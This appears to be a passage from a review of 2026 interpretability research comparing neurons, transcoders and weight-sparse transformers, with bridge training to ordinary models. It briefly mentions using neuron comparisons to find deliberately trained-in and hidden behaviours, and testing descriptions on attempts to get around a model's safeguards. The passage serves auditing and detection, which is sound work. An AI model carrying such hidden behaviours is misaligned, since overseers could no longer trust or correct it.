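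The neurons of Gemma 3 4B still contained information about the phrases. A simple classifier could detect a phrase from eight neurons almost as well as from eight transcoder features. This is consistent with superposition, in which many rare features are each spread over several neurons that also do other things. It also agrees with the earlier prediction that superposition would be strongest in the first layers of a language model. But a classifier can find patterns that the model never uses, and Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the original model represents these phrases as separate features.

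Transcoders can also separate concepts in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and all three also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that each combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. A researcher with the neuron graph would have had to infer from the three neurons together that the model was representing red.

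In the sort test described earlier, Claude was also noticeably worse at matching passages to neurons than to transcoder features when the passages came from across the whole range of activations. When it saw only the passages that activated each neuron or feature most, it was about equally accurate on both.

Neurons are a sensible starting point for questions about late layers, particularly if nobody has published transcoders for the model. Transcoders are the better choice for early layers and for very specific concepts. Researchers could also combine the two by initializing a transcoder's features to the directions that neurons read. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this, training reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead features.

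### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata argues that researchers misinterpreted the examples that first led them to propose superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second example.

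InceptionV1 was also unusually hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable, which Cammarata blames on problems with the network's design. Later design improvements made 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. If a lack of space made unrelated concepts share neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most mixing. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

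This is good evidence against the standard account of InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models, which probably have to represent a much larger number of rare features, such as individual names and phrases.

Cammarata's evidence on language models comes mainly from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many neurons seemed to have acquired extra uses by a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

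The 90% figure depends on how closely related two uses have to be to count as one job, and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Even a neuron whose uses have a common origin can be ambiguous in a graph, because the reader still has to work out which use is relevant to the prompt.

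Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In their samples from open models, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. One neuron, for example, promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs even though it promotes the same word for both. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. When a model needs many neurons to recall a fact, those neurons generally represent related concepts.

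These findings address all three objections to neurons that Shone and Dunlap listed. However, the 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment. A neuron may still play different roles in different contexts, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The figure also relies on the Jacobian lens to identify concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They report that models do much more processing outside these concepts, so the lens could miss some of what a neuron contributes.

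In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that models compress features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. The residual stream needs compression more, and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Linsefors also points to the method described earlier that splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. It found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition among the neurons would lead us to expect more.

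Turner and colleagues measured accidental connections in a one-layer model, and they describe its neurons as polysemantic too. But the connections they measured run through the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition. If Linsefors is right, researchers don't need transcoders to separate the concepts within neurons. They would still need a graph for each prompt to see which connections mattered, because many connections between neurons in different layers would be accidental.

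### What happens to the weak activations

Most arguments for using neurons concern strong activations, so their force depends on how much the weak ones matter. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The weak activations may still matter, because a small rise in prediction loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute, as it was in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

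The group that writes as inneratom-ai found that the test had also left out the neurons in Qwen's shared expert, which runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues had kept all of these neurons. Counting them, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai reduced this to 12% with the same rise in loss.

They then applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons they had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so they kept about 4,600 neurons per layer on average. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually kept between 32 and 128 per layer and then applied their learned correction. A model pruned to so few neurons can outperform a transcoder without staying close to the original.

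These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because a model needs far more neurons to predict all kinds of text than to choose between "is" and "are". The numbers also suggest that a full neuron-level account of even one token's computation would be far too long to read, so researchers still have to select the neurons that matter for a particular question.

The router in a mixture of experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons have fewer chances to respond to unrelated text. In two other models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

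Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions could predict when the neurons fired. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. Simulating the activations from the description is harder. For strong activations, the simulated values achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair of the damage caused by removing the neuron. Paulo and Belrose got a worse result with transcoder descriptions, but they replaced a whole layer at once.

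The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text matters most. Researchers want to interpret models partly to anticipate behaviour in untested situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests trying nonsense text, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's clone of Haiku produced mostly error nodes on a prompt of that last kind. A neuron graph would contain active neurons instead, but their descriptions might not fit the unusual text.

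### Neurons in safety work

Neurons are especially convenient for comparing versions of a model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights but keeps the same set of neurons, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after without training new transcoders. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to find which neurons were responsible for behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

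They also tried neurons on two other tasks. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A team with labelled examples would therefore probably do better to train a classifier for detection. Neurons are more useful when there are no labelled examples yet.

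### Training a model with few connections

Even a readable neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the number they kept, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so training under this limit favors keeping each concept in one place.

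The models learned to predict Python code. To test how readable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss on code.

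The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit therefore shows why the head attends to the opening mark, which an ordinary attribution graph can't show.

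Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.01 over 200. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that ordinary models use a similar method, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

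These three circuits (the third tracks a variable's type) were among the simplest the researchers could find, and each took about a day to interpret. In more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

The main drawback of a sparse model is that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think even specialised hardware couldn't fully close the gap, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They would like to train a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look in it for mechanisms that might also occur in larger models.

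With the same number of non-zero weights, a larger sparse model was more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Later, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presented a language model that limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are non-zero. Its main version keeps only the eight strongest neurons in each MLP layer, and making the layers moderately wider can offset the loss in performance. The neurons are highly readable, so researchers can use the model to check whether a trained decomposition finds the right units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models had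 explanations of their own, a far larger share than in an ordinary model used for comparison.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

Studying a sparse model trained independently explains only that model. To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. This makes the sparse model a clone. Unlike a replacement model, it reproduces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, using few connections throughout.

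Let *h*ᵢ be the ordinary model's residual stream before layer *i*, counting attention and MLP layers separately, and *k*ᵢ the sparse model's. The bridge has an encoder *f*ᵢ that predicts *k*ᵢ from *h*ᵢ and a decoder *g*ᵢ that does the reverse. Besides the usual prediction loss, training penalises errors in both translations. It also runs mixtures of the two models and adds

KL(*y*‖*S*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ))) + KL(*y*‖*D*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ)))

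Here *y* is the ordinary model's prediction, and *S*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ are the rest of the sparse and ordinary models from layer *i* onwards. In the first term, a run starts in the ordinary model and finishes in the sparse one, and in the second it does the opposite. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, each of which can come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. Gao and colleagues trained only on mixtures that switch between the models once.

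The bridges should make it harder for the sparse model to skip steps. If it worked out an answer several layers early, its residual stream would contain information that the ordinary model hadn't yet computed, and the simple encoder would predict that information poorly. However, the two models could still differ in how they compute the result of each layer.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer ordinary model. In the sparse model, they found a unit that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the unit to indicate a single mark, and used the bridge to translate the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a unit that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon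 rose less.

Gao and colleagues made both changes just before the last attention or MLP layer. The results are evidence that the ordinary model represents these properties in the directions that the bridges predict, but they don't test whether it computed them by the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues picked the two units by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

Training a bridged model to cover everything a leading model can do would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on text related to a single important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The sparse model would then have much less to learn, but explanations drawn from it might not hold outside that text.
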